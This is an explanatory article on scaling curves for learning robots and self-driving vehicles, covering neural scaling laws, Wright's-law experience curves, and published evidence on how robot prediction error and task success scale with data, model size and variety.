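# Scaling curves for robots and self-driving vehicles

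## Three kinds of improvement curve and the parts of a learning robot

A learning robot is a machine whose behaviour comes largely from a neural network trained on examples, rather than from hand-written rules. Robot arms that fold laundry, humanoids and self-driving cars all fit this description to some degree. Many of their developers hope that these machines will improve as language models did, along curves regular enough for a company to estimate in advance the gains from more data and computing power.

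Discussions of that hope tend to confuse three curves that measure different things. A neural scaling law links a model's error to its training data, size or computing power. An experience curve, also known as Wright's law, links the cost of a unit to the number of units ever made. A Moore's-law-style trend links an improvement only to the passing of time. Even careful writing mixes them. *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a loop in which better models attract investment, investment matures the hardware, and better hardware collects more data. In theory, VerWey writes, the loop could produce "a new scaling law similar to Moore's Law", meaning steadily better robots at steady or falling cost. This claim covers both performance and price, and leaves open whether data, production or the passing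 of time drives the improvement.

### Error against data, size and computing power

The scaling law that robotics hopes to copy comes from language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They then measured each model's loss on text outside its training set. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next. Where only one ingredient was in short supply, the loss followed a power law, a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor:

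L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076, for N parameters

L(D) = (D₀ / D)^0.095, for D tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050, for computing power C, spent in the best way

N₀, D₀ and C₀ are constants that depend on details such as how the software cuts text into tokens. The exponents determine how fast the loss falls, and they are small. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. If the formula for computing power is taken literally, halving the loss takes 2^20 (roughly a million) times as much computing power. The gains impressed people because they were dependable, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end, though they pointed out that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

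Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote that flattening into the formula. From more than 400 training runs they fitted

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the floor, the loss that even an ideal model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. Only the part of the loss above the floor follows power laws, so extending a straight line through the total loss will eventually overestimate the improvement.

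The formula can also be used to decide how to split a fixed computing budget between model size and training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so at a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on less text. For ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same computing budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

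Two careful teams drew very different advice from the same kind of experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the training steps over the course of a run. The earlier team had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory that shares its title with VerWey's primer, later work traces most of the gap to the training algorithm's settings and to how each team counted parameters and computing power. Either way, an exponent depends partly on how it is measured. The same caution applies to fits for robots, which rest on far fewer runs.

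Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on many more tokens than that, because a small model takes less computation to run. That should also matter for any machine that has to carry its own computer.

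### Cost against output, and cost against time

The experience curve is older. It goes back to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft costs, and it is a power law too:

cost of unit x = (cost of unit 1) × x^(−w)

People usually quote the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output, instead of the exponent w. At a learning rate of 20%, each doubling leaves 80% of the cost, so 2^(−w) = 0.8 and w = −ln 0.8 / ln 2, or about 0.32. *Unit Formulation*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's cost guidance, works through this case and calls it an "80 percent" curve, after the share that remains. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800 and the fourth $640. After ten doublings, from 1 unit to 1,024, the cost is 0.8^10, or about 11%, of the original. Each 20% reduction takes twice as many additional units as the one before, and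 the tenth takes 512.

Solar panels are the standard success story. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* puts their learning rate at 20% over more than four decades. Small differences in that rate matter over many doublings. Between 1976 and 2019, cumulative capacity grew from 0.3 to 578,553 megawatts, nearly 21 doublings, while the price fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt. A constant 20% rate would have brought the price to about $1, and the two end points imply a rate nearer 24%. Our World in Data also warns that most technologies do not follow this pattern. Bicycles and fridges, for instance, have not become exponentially cheaper as factories made more of them.

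A Moore's-law-style trend replaces output with time:

cost in year t = (cost in year 0) × e^(−mt)

Gordon Moore himself predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, or grow by about 40% a year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied the generalised version of Moore's law to the costs of 53 technologies and found that the rate m differs greatly among them. For example, solar modules had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, while the price of coal had fluctuated for 150 years without any long-term trend.

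The time trend and the experience curve are often impossible to tell apart in the data, even though the first ties progress to time and the second ties it to production. As Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* recounts, the political scientist Devendra Sahal pointed out the reason in 1979. If cumulative output grows exponentially, as e^(gt), substituting it for x in the experience curve gives a cost proportional to e^(−wgt), which is a time trend with m = w × g. If output doubles every two years, g is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 a year. With a 20% learning rate, m is about 0.11, and the cost falls by about 11% a year. The same result follows more simply from the fact that 80% of the cost remains after two years, so the square root of 0.8, or about 89%, remains after one.

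Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked this on 62 technologies. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and the measured values of w were close to m / g. When they forecast from past dates using only earlier data, Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, showed that the two laws even have the same expected forecasting error when output grows at a constant rate. Wright's law should forecast better than Moore's only where production grows unevenly, and in most of the historical series it does not.

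A neat line on a chart of cost against output is therefore weak evidence that making more units causes the savings. The chart would look much the same whether progress was, as the newsletter What's New Under the Sun puts it, entirely due to learning or entirely due to something else. Better evidence comes from the Second World War, when military need rather than low prices set the demand for weapons. Our World in Data describes a study by Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer in which prices fell as wartime production surged, and the decline slowed again once demand shrank.

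The distinction matters when production growth speeds up or slows down. Suppose a robot component has followed the example above, and its output then begins to double every five years instead of every two. If production drives the cost, the cost will fall by about 4% a year instead of 11%. A forecaster who had fitted the trend to time would still project 11%.

### How a learning robot works

VerWey lists five hardware systems that nearly all robots share: a structure, actuators (motors and other parts that produce movement), a power supply, computers and sensors. The program that controls the robot is called the policy, and is usually a neural network. Cameras, joint encoders and perhaps touch or force sensors provide readings, the policy computes an action from them, and the motors carry it out. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats. A self-driving car runs the same kind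 of loop, with steering, throttle and brakes in place of joints.

In the notation of *Physical AI*, somewhat simplified, a policy is a conditional probability

π(next H actions | history, instruction, body)

The history contains past sensor readings and actions, the instruction might be "open the bottle", and the last term describes the particular robot. Many systems predict a short run of H actions at once instead of a single one. The actions may be joint angles, gripper positions or some other command that lower-level control software can execute.

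Imitation learning is the most direct way to obtain such a policy. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A person steers the robot through a task by teleoperation, using controls connected to the machine, while a computer records the camera images, the robot's state and the movements. During training, the network predicts the next action from a moment in the recording, and the training process adjusts the parameters to bring that prediction closer to what the person did. Language models learn to predict the next word in a very similar way, which explains much of the optimism about scaling. However, one passage of existing text yields many training examples without extra work, whereas each teleoperated example takes the time of a robot and a person, and Potter notes that there is no public stock of robot data comparable to the text of the internet.

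Developers make the most of scarce robot data by training in stages. Pretraining uses large, mixed data from many tasks, and often many robots, to teach a network broadly useful behaviour. Post-training then specialises it for a particular machine, task or standard of quality, using selected demonstrations or reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves from the outcomes of its own attempts. A policy built for reuse in this way is a robot foundation model. If it starts from a network already trained on images and text, it is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. That earlier training provides a good deal of knowledge about what bottles look like and what "open" means. But as *Physical AI* observes, recognising a bottle is only one part of opening it. The robot also needs to grasp the bottle, respond to the resistance of the cap, and detect that the cap has come off.

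There are two ways to test the result. Open-loop evaluation gives the policy a recording and measures how closely its predicted actions match the recorded ones. Its mistakes don't affect what happens next, because the recording is fixed. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy controls a real or simulated machine and must deal with the results of its own actions.

The difference can be large, because errors compound. A slightly misplaced gripper puts the robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. *Physical AI* cites a 2010 result by Ross and Bagnell that quantifies this. If an imitating policy errs with probability ε at each step in the situations its teacher would meet, its total error over a task of T steps can exceed the teacher's by an amount that grows as fast as ε × T². The policy has T chances to make its first mistake, which can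 spoil all the remaining steps. Doubling the length of a task can therefore quadruple the extra error even if the open-loop error stays the same. This is the worst case, and a policy that knows how to recover does better. A method called DAgger reduces this growth by letting the learner act and having an expert label the situations it gets into. Under suitable assumptions, the extra error then grows only in proportion to T.

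### From inputs to useful work

Five stages connect a training budget to a useful robot: inputs (data, model size and computing power), prediction error, task success, reliability and useful deployment. Neural scaling laws describe how inputs affect prediction error. Experience curves are relevant mainly to deployment, because a robot's price helps determine whether anyone will buy it. None of the three curves describes the steps in the middle, and a regular trend at one step does not guarantee a regular trend at the next.

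*Physical AI* argues that the language-model recipe relies on assumptions that hold less well for robots. The recipe treats every unit of data as equally informative, but robot recordings are so similar that much of a dataset is effectively repetition. It also accounts only for computing power, leaving out robot time, operators and the work of resetting objects after each attempt. Fitted scaling laws for robot models do exist, but these complications affect them.

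The link between prediction error and task success is even weaker. *Physical AI* cites robomimic, a study of imitation learning for robot arms. In that study, the saved version of a policy with the lowest validation loss (its error on recordings held back from training) performed significantly worse than the version that succeeded most often when run. One possible explanation is that errors compound. Another is that the loss averages over every moment of a recording, while a few moments of contact may determine whether a grasp holds.

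A higher success rate does not necessarily make a robot reliable. A policy that succeeds in 95% of trials is good enough for a demonstration, but at 200 jobs a day it fails ten times, and someone has to notice and fix each failure. Deployment adds the costs of the robot, its maintenance and that person's wages, so halving the hardware cost helps little if each robot still needs an attendant.

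## How prediction error falls with data, model size and computing power

Researchers have measured how prediction error depends on data, model size and computing power more thoroughly than any later step between training a robot and making it useful. A computer can score a network's predictions against held-out recordings at any point in training, whereas measuring a success rate requires a robot, a person to reset the scene, and minutes of attention for every attempt. Most scaling laws for robots therefore describe open-loop error, which is measured without letting the network control the robot.

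### Fitting a curve and reading its exponent

A team trains a family of networks that share a design but differ in size. It measures each network's error on held-out data many times during training and plots the results against computing power, with logarithmic scales on both axes. Each network's error falls and then flattens, with larger networks flattening later and at a lower error. For each amount of computing power, the team keeps only the lowest error that any network reached. These points form the lower envelope, or frontier. The team fits a curve to the frontier, extends it beyond the computing power used so far, and trains a larger network to check whether its error matches the prediction.

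A power law without a floor is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the size of its exponent is the steepness of the line. Suppose, for illustration, that error is proportional to D^(−0.1), where D is the amount of data. Ten times the data then multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, a cut of 21%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.1) = 2^10, or about 1,000, times the data. If error is instead proportional to D^(−0.3), halving it takes about ten times the data.

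| Exponent (illustrative) | Cut in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.5% | about 10^15 times as much |
| 0.05 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |
| 0.1 | 21% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.3 | 50% | about 10 times |

A company with 10,000 hours of recordings would need 100,000 hours to halve its error if the exponent is 0.3, and ten million hours if it is 0.1. Both relationships would be straight lines on a log-log chart, so saying that a robot model "follows a power law" means little without the exponent. If the error has a floor, the figures in the table apply only to the part of the error above it.

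### A familiar shape with shifting coefficients

Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, applied the procedure from language to agents that see and act. Most of their data came from a video game because they wanted enough recordings to avoid training any network on the same moment twice. The 8.6 years of human play they had from the multiplayer game *Bleeding Edge* was enough. Their robot dataset, RT-1, held only 14 days of people operating an arm.

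The team trained networks for two jobs: imitation learning, and world modelling, in which the network predicts the next image from earlier images and actions. The images entered the network in one of two formats: either a separate program, the tokenizer, cut each image into 256 or 540 tokens, or a small network compressed the whole image into a single vector. Power laws much like those of language models appeared in both jobs. The advice on how to spend a larger budget, however, changed from one set-up to the next. The team fitted

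best model size ∝ C^a and best amount of data ∝ C^b

where C is computing power and a + b is about 1.

| Job and image format | a | b | With ten times the computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| World modelling, 256 tokens | 0.49 | 0.51 | model 3.1 times larger, 3.2 times the data |
| World modelling, 540 tokens | 0.62 | 0.37 | model 4.2 times larger, 2.3 times the data |
| Imitation, 540 tokens | 0.32 | 0.68 | model 2.1 times larger, 4.8 times the data |
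| Imitation, single vector | 0.66 | 0.34 | model 4.6 times larger, 2.2 times the data |

The 256-token world model happens to match the equal split that Hoffmann and colleagues found for language. The tokenized imitation model needs much more data, and Pearce and colleagues attribute this to how little it learns from each recorded moment. Each moment has 540 image tokens and 16 action tokens. A world model learns from its errors in predicting the image tokens, which make up 97% of the total, while an imitation model learns only from its errors on the remaining 3%. Actions are also more ambiguous than images, since a player may run straight ahead to chase an enemy, escape one or reach a checkpoint.

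The researchers tested this explanation on tiny networks trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare. Scoring only the last of every 16 characters and sorting the possible answers into two groups lowered the exponent a from 0.63 to 0.15. The exponents therefore depend on how a team sets up the prediction problem, so a robotics company can't assume that those measured for language models apply to its own models.

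The exponents also depend on the fitting method. For imitation with a single vector per image, fitting the frontier directly gave a = 0.66. Using Hoffmann and colleagues' approach, fitting the full formula with a floor to the same training runs gave 0.47. With ten times the computing power, the recommended model is 4.6 times larger under the first method and 3 times larger under the second.

Pearce and colleagues tested their law on a larger run, training a world model with 894 million parameters on about ten times the computing power used to fit it. The best model size and amount of data agreed well with the forecast. The actual loss differed from the predicted loss, which they attributed to training settings they had not tuned. Their evidence for robots is more limited. World models trained on RT-1 also followed regular curves, but the networks in their most detailed RT-1 experiment had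 fewer than a million parameters.

### Company results at larger scale

*GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, which the robotics company Generalist AI published in November 2025, measured prediction error on real manipulation and with a far larger dataset. The company had 270,000 hours of recordings from homes, warehouses and workplaces.

One experiment varied model size and measured error on a long task absent from the training data. The model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while one with 6 billion kept improving and one with 7 billion did better still. Generalist AI compares the stall to "ossification", a term from language-model research. It describes the difference between the models as a phase transition and says that networks below some size cannot absorb large amounts of physical experience.

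The data do not require that reading, because an ordinary scaling law would also produce a plateau at 1 billion parameters. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, the error of a model of fixed size always levels off as data increases, because more data cannot remove the part that comes from having too few parameters. Three model sizes are too few to show a sharp threshold in addition to this plateau.

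The other experiment varied the amount of pretraining data. Generalist AI pretrained models on subsets of different sizes, then post-trained each one on 16 sets of tasks at once, including building with Lego, packing fast food and handling clothes. Error fell with more pretraining on all 16. The company summarised the relation as

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where L is the prediction error after post-training, D is the number of recorded trajectories used in pretraining, and D_c and α are constants fitted for each set of tasks. It uses such fits to estimate how much data a customer's task would need, and for clothes handling it extended the curve to a billion trajectories.

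Generalist AI also tested its models on real robots in blind comparisons, where the evaluators did not know which model they were watching. With 5.6 hours of task-specific training, models with more pretraining succeeded more often on average. The highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, required the full pretraining dataset and more than 550 hours of recordings for the task. These results are evidence that the pretraining that lowers prediction error also improves performance on real robots. But the formula predicts only the error, so nobody could have used it to calculate the 99% success rate. Generalist AI also chose the data, tasks and tests, so the results are weak evidence of how the curve would look on someone else's robots.

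*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company's robotics team, describes a vision-language-action model pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of manipulation recorded with handheld grippers. Because its computing budget was limited, the team used only about 20,000 hours for the scaling experiments. It trained a model with 5 billion parameters on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of that amount, and found that more data gave a lower error. On the two smallest subsets, the error fell and then rose again during training, a sign that the model was overfitting, or memorising its examples instead of learning what they had in common. The team also compared models of about 2.6, 5 and 10 billion parameters. Larger models had lower errors, but the differences between model sizes were smaller than those between amounts of data.

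Xiaomi's team did not fit a formula, but it did test the same models on real robots. It gave every model the same post-training, then had each one attempt four tidying and packing tasks in rooms that were new to it.

| Pretraining of the 5-billion-parameter model | Overall success |
|---|---|
| no action pretraining | 26% |
| about 2,500 hours | 53% |
| about 10,000 hours | 69% |
| about 20,000 hours | 75% |

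With 20,000 hours of pretraining, the smallest model reached 61% success and the largest 79%. Xiaomi Robotics wrote on the accompanying web page, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), that success rises "steadily and predictably" and that the gains "show no signs of saturation". Success did rise, but the first 2,500 hours added 27 points and the last 10,000 added 6, and without a fitted curve there is no prediction to check. The headline figure of 100,000 hours is also well outside the range the team measured.

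Xiaomi's and GEN-0's results on model size are compatible, since a model of 2.6 billion parameters may be nearly large enough for 20,000 hours of recordings, while a model of 1 billion is too small for a dataset many times larger. The largest test of model size so far is *ScaleVLA* (2026), which attached a robot controller to a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters. Performance rose with the size of the underlying model on four simulated benchmarks, and on a real robot the largest version inserted a charger more reliably than a version built on a 2-billion-parameter model. The benefit was greatest where robot data was scarce. Larger vision-language models have usually also learned more from images and text, so part of the gain probably comes from knowledge acquired before robot training.

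### Which curve to extend

Some error must remain however much data a model is trained on, because people fold the same shirt in different ways and cameras miss things such as how firmly a hand is gripping. GEN-0's formula has no term for this error. As D grows, (D_c / D)^α falls towards zero, which would mean that a model could eventually predict every human movement exactly.

Omitting the floor matters most in long extrapolations. For example, if a hypothetical model's true error is 0.6 + 0.4 × D^(−0.2), where D is the amount of data as a multiple of the starting dataset, the error is 1.00 at the start and 0.85 with ten times the data. A power law without a floor that passes through those two points has an exponent of about 0.07 and predicts an error of 0.53 at 10,000 times the data. The true error would be 0.66, and it could never fall below 0.6.

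Several teams that pretrain on egocentric video, filmed from the viewpoint of a person at work, have fitted a different curve altogether. *HumanScale* (2026) used between 100 and 5,000 hours of such video and measured the action error after post-training on a robot. The results fitted

L = a − b ln(D)

with an R² (the share of the variation that the fit accounts for) of 0.86 on tasks seen in post-training and 0.94 on unseen ones. *Motus2* (2026) found the same shape between 2,000 and 20,000 hours, and according to *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), so did an earlier project called EgoScale, which used more than 20,000 hours. Under this law every tenfold increase in data removes the same amount of error, rather than the same percentage. It cannot hold for ever either, because the error would eventually become negative.

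A power law and a logarithmic law are hard to tell apart over a short range of data, because D^(−α) is approximately 1 − α ln(D) when the exponent α is small. With an exponent of 0.07, ten times the data leaves 85% of the error under the power law and 84% under the logarithmic law. Noise between training runs could easily hide a difference that small, so a good fit to either curve over a tenfold or hundredfold increase in data is weak evidence of how error will fall over the next hundredfold increase.

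Dyna Robotics, which sells robots to laundries and restaurants, measured prediction error as training data grew from 1,000 to 1 million hours of human video. According to gmagazine's report on the company's technical paper, error on held-out human recordings fell with an exponent of 0.018, so a thousand times more data reduced it by only about 12%. The exponent was 0.071 on recordings from robots that the model had never trained on.

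In tests by Dyna Robotics (2026), error on robot recordings fell from 0.180 to 0.174, 0.124 and 0.117 as the amount of human data increased. Most of the improvement came in the second step, a drop of 29% compared with 3% in the first and 6% in the third, although the company's press release said that robot performance improves "smoothly and predictably with every added hour of human data". After post-training, the average score on 14 real tasks rose more evenly, from 20% to 28%, 45% and 53%. That average included turning a key in a lockbox, on which the model trained on the largest dataset scored 90% and all the others scored zero.

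*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to choose between curves. The team trained world models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of public video recordings from 12 kinds of robot. A fixed network, the encoder, turns each image into numerical features, and the world model predicts how those features, rather than the pixels, will change when the robot carries out given actions. The team measured the average error over nine predicted steps, using real recordings from the DROID project and simulated kitchens from the RoboCasa benchmark.

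They then fitted four candidate curves to the frontier of the models with up to 2 billion parameters, and measured how far each curve was from the results of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Curve | Miss on DROID | Miss on RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor: E + A × C^α | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Second-order power law: E + A × C^(α − γ ln C) | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| Broken neural scaling law | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
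| Unified neural scaling law | 0.0014 | 0.0057 |

The second-order law, whose exponent changes with computing power, extrapolated best. All the misses look small, but the curves differ widely in how much further the error could fall. On RoboCasa, the error floor is 0.075 under the ordinary power law and 0.171 under the second-order law. At the largest training budget, the published formulas give errors of about 0.175 and 0.183, respectively. More computing power could therefore remove more than half of that error under the ordinary law, but only about 7% under the second-order law. Zholus and colleagues conclude that their models are close to saturation with the present data and training method.

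This is a much better test than fitting a line without checking its predictions, but it has limits. The team used the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models to choose the curve, so no larger model was left to test it independently. The second-order law also describes the data without explaining how models learn. Below roughly 10^18 arithmetic operations, not far under the smallest training run, it implies that more computing power makes predictions worse.

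The world models did not scale predictably with an earlier version of the encoder. When the team trained them to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, the fitted error floor fell. The "irreducible" error in such a formula is therefore irreducible only for a given dataset and training method.

### What carries over from language models

According to *Physical AI*, the language-model recipe assumes that all data is equally informative, that computing power is the only cost, and that a lower loss means a better model.

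The assumption that all data is equally informative fails most plainly. *Physical AI* notes that even for text, returns diminish rapidly once training repeats the data more than about four times, so the near-repetition in robot recordings matters. Generalist AI found that the quality and diversity of its data mattered more than the volume. The company pretrained models on eight datasets collected in different ways and post-trained each model on ten sets of long tasks. Prediction error on the dexterity tasks varied by less than 5% between the best and worst datasets, and the ranking of the datasets depended on the measure used. On tasks from real workplaces, the dataset that led to the highest prediction error also led to the best score on reverse KL divergence, which penalises a policy for producing actions unlike the recorded ones.

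Some hours of recording therefore improve a model more than others, and a curve plotted against hours applies only to data collected in the same way. A company that records its next 100,000 hours in only a few kitchens should expect less improvement than its curve predicts.

The assumption about cost fails for most robotics teams. Advice to grow the model and the dataset together is little help to a laboratory that cannot obtain more recordings. Zholus and colleagues, who were in that position, trained on the same public recordings several times. They expect further progress to need more varied data rather than more parameters alone. Companies with very large datasets, however, are again limited by computing power. Xiaomi owned about five times as much data as it had the computing power to use in its scaling experiments.

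The most contested of the three assumptions is that a lower loss means a better model. Pearce and colleagues argue that loss should be a good guide when there is enough data to avoid any repetition. They attribute the weak link reported in earlier robot studies to small, fixed datasets, where networks train repeatedly on the same examples. They reanalysed published results from Atari games and NetHack, and found a correlation between loss and game score stronger than −0.94 in every game. But robot training seldom meets their condition. Xiaomi's models overfitted on thousands of hours of recordings, and RoboJEPA's models reused their data.

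Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, tested whether models with lower prediction error succeed more often on a real robot. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations to pick up a green ball with a low-cost arm and drop it in a basket. The study compared the error of 82 saved models on held-out demonstrations with their results in 930 real attempts. Within each kind of policy, models with lower error tended to succeed more often, but the number of demonstrations explained the whole relationship. Among models trained on the same number of demonstrations, error did not predict which would work better.

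Prediction error was a misleading way to compare different kinds of policy. At 200 demonstrations, policies with lower errors tended to succeed less often, and the one with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. This is partly because the policies predict movements of different lengths, and errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts. But the policy with the lowest error never moved the arm in 96% of its attempts, which accounts for most of its failures. The demonstrations began with a short pause before the person started, and the policy had apparently learned to wait. When Cowling cut the pauses out of the training data, success in matched comparisons rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70.

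Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal that a policy will fail to start moving, because the person in them always starts eventually. A fairer comparison is between SmolVLA and π0.5, which predict movements of the same length. Their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but they succeeded in 38% and 73% of attempts. Among the attempts in which the arm moved at all, the success rates were 71% and 73%. The prediction error was therefore useful for judging how well a policy performs a movement, but gave almost no information about whether it would start one. Results from one task on one cheap arm don't establish whether the same is true of models trained on 100,000 hours of data, but a larger dataset would not by itself add this kind of failure to the validation set.

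Cowling also found that loss and error can move in opposite directions. Many modern policies learn by removing noise that the training program has added to recordings, and their loss measures how well they remove it. For two of these policies, the loss on held-out data rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the actions they produced stayed level or fell by up to 29%. A chart of the loss alone could therefore suggest that training had failed.

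RoboJEPA provides the best evidence that prediction error is a useful guide to a robot's success. Its models control a robot by predicting the results of many possible actions and choosing the sequence that ends closest to a picture of the goal. On simple reaching tasks in simulation, success rose steadily as computing power increased and prediction error fell. When the arm had to go around an obstacle, this pattern disappeared, and smaller models often beat larger ones. The pattern returned after the team trained the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two. Prediction error seems to be a dependable guide when a model's training task resembles the way the robot will use the model. On a real arm, the model with 8 billion parameters grasped objects in 67% of attempts, lifted them in 50%, and picked and placed them in 27%. The rates for the model with 4 billion parameters were 60%,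 30% and 21%.

Whether prediction error falls also depends on whether it is measured on recordings of robots or of humans. gmagazine reports that when Dyna Robotics added 50,000 hours of video without action labels, error on unfamiliar robot recordings fell from 0.340 to 0.120, while error on human recordings rose slightly. A team that measured error only on the human recordings would have discarded its most useful change.

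A single average can hide a similar difference within one scene. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) trained world models on video from 14,000 people and scored the predicted hands separately from the objects they touched. With more data, hand predictions came close to their limit, but predictions of what the hands did to objects remained far behind. In one example, the best model put a pair of hands in almost exactly the right place but showed the paper they were folding in the wrong shape throughout. Dong and colleagues expect closing this gap to depend on how developers train such models as well as how much video they use.

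## How task success rises with more varied demonstrations

Prediction error changes gradually, but an attempt at a task usually either succeeds or fails. As error falls smoothly, the success rate can therefore barely change, climb steeply or follow an S-shaped curve, depending on the task and how good the policy already is.

### From smooth error to uneven success

Suppose that a task takes 20 movements, that one failed movement ruins the whole attempt, and that failures are independent of one another. If each movement fails with probability ε, then

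success rate = (1 − ε)^20

Suppose also that ε halves whenever the training data grows tenfold, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3.

| Training data | Failure rate of each movement | Success on a 1-movement task | Success on a 20-movement task |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting amount | 32% | 68% | less than 0.1% |
| 10 times | 16% | 84% | 3% |
| 100 times | 8% | 92% | 19% |
| 1,000 times | 4% | 96% | 44% |
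| 10,000 times | 2% | 98% | 67% |
| 100,000 times | 1% | 99% | 82% |

After the first tenfold increase, a team working on the long task would have gained 3 points and might conclude that more data was useless. Going from 100 to 1,000 times the starting amount adds 25 points, and after that the gains shrink again, even though the policy improves at the same rate throughout. On real tasks, a policy that can retry a missed grasp will do better than the formula predicts. Tolerances can also hide progress. If a gripper has to land within a centimetre of a bottle's neck, cutting its typical error from five centimetres to three makes little difference to the success rate.

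Giving partial credit shows progress that a count of complete successes misses. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured both complete successes and the share of subtasks that a robot finished. On one task, a model finished 66% of the subtasks on average but never completed the whole task.

### More places and objects, or more repetitions

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) also used partial credit in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, an unusually large study of how variety in the training data affects real robots. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which people can carry from room to room without a robot, and ran more than 15,000 trials on a robot arm. Each policy learned a single task. In most of the experiments, the arm either picked up a capped bottle, tipped it over a mug and put it on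 a coaster, or picked up a computer mouse and placed it facing forward on a mouse pad. Testers gave up to three points for each stage and divided the total by the maximum, so a perfect score was 1. To keep the comparison fair, they tested the policies in shuffled order and started each one with the objects in the same positions.

The team varied the training data in three ways. It used up to 32 objects in one environment, one object in up to 32 environments, or up to 32 environments that each had their own object. An environment here means a real place with its own lighting, background and clutter. All tests took place with objects or in environments that the policy had never met. The distance from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

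1 − score = β × X^(−α)

where X is the number of objects, environments or environment-object pairs.

| What varied in training | α, pouring | α, mouse | Cut in the gap from doubling X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.70 | 0.70 | 39% and 38% |
| Environments | 0.84 | 0.47 | 44% and 28% |
| Environment-object pairs | 0.58 | 0.68 | 33% and 38% |

Repeating the task in the same settings helped much less. Scores stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations per pair, or about 400 for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. In the largest dataset, with 64 objects spread over 16 environments, the pouring score was 0.76 with 200 demonstrations and 0.73 with 6,400. Variety helped even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same. About 900 pouring demonstrations from 8 pairs gave a score of 0.63, and the same number from 32 pairs gave 0.84.

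Based on these results, Lin and colleagues recommend collecting data in as many environments as possible, with one new object and about 50 demonstrations in each. Using several objects per environment helped when there were few environments, but made almost no difference with 16. The team then tested this approach on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers. Four people collected the data for both in one afternoon, from 32 environments per task. The resulting policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts in eight unfamiliar environments. Each task had 40 trials, so a measured 90% is compatible with a true rate of about 77% to 96%.

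Much of the benefit seems to come from better vision. Enlarging the part of the network that processes images raised the pouring score from 0.66 to 0.90, while enlarging the part that generates movements did not help. That would explain why new rooms helped more than repetitions, since the movements needed to pick up a bottle vary less than its surroundings do. Tasks that demand finer movements may well need more repetitions, as Lin and colleagues expect. In *The Curse of Precision* (2026), the failure rate on three tasks did fall as a power law in the number of demonstrations.

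The evidence that variety helps is much stronger than the evidence for a power law or any other particular formula. Lin and colleagues fitted each curve to six points, too few to fit an error floor. They extended the curve for mouse arrangement to predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 environment-object pairs, but did not test this. An exponential curve, in which every extra pair removes the same percentage of the remaining gap, fits the same six published scores better (a correlation of 0.99 against 0.94) and reaches 0.99 with about 57 pairs. For pouring, the power law fits better. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) used a similar design with policies that receive a box marking the target object, and exponential and saturating curves fitted best over its range of 1 to 16 objects. Someone planning to go from 90% to 99% needs to know which formula holds to estimate how much more data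 to collect.

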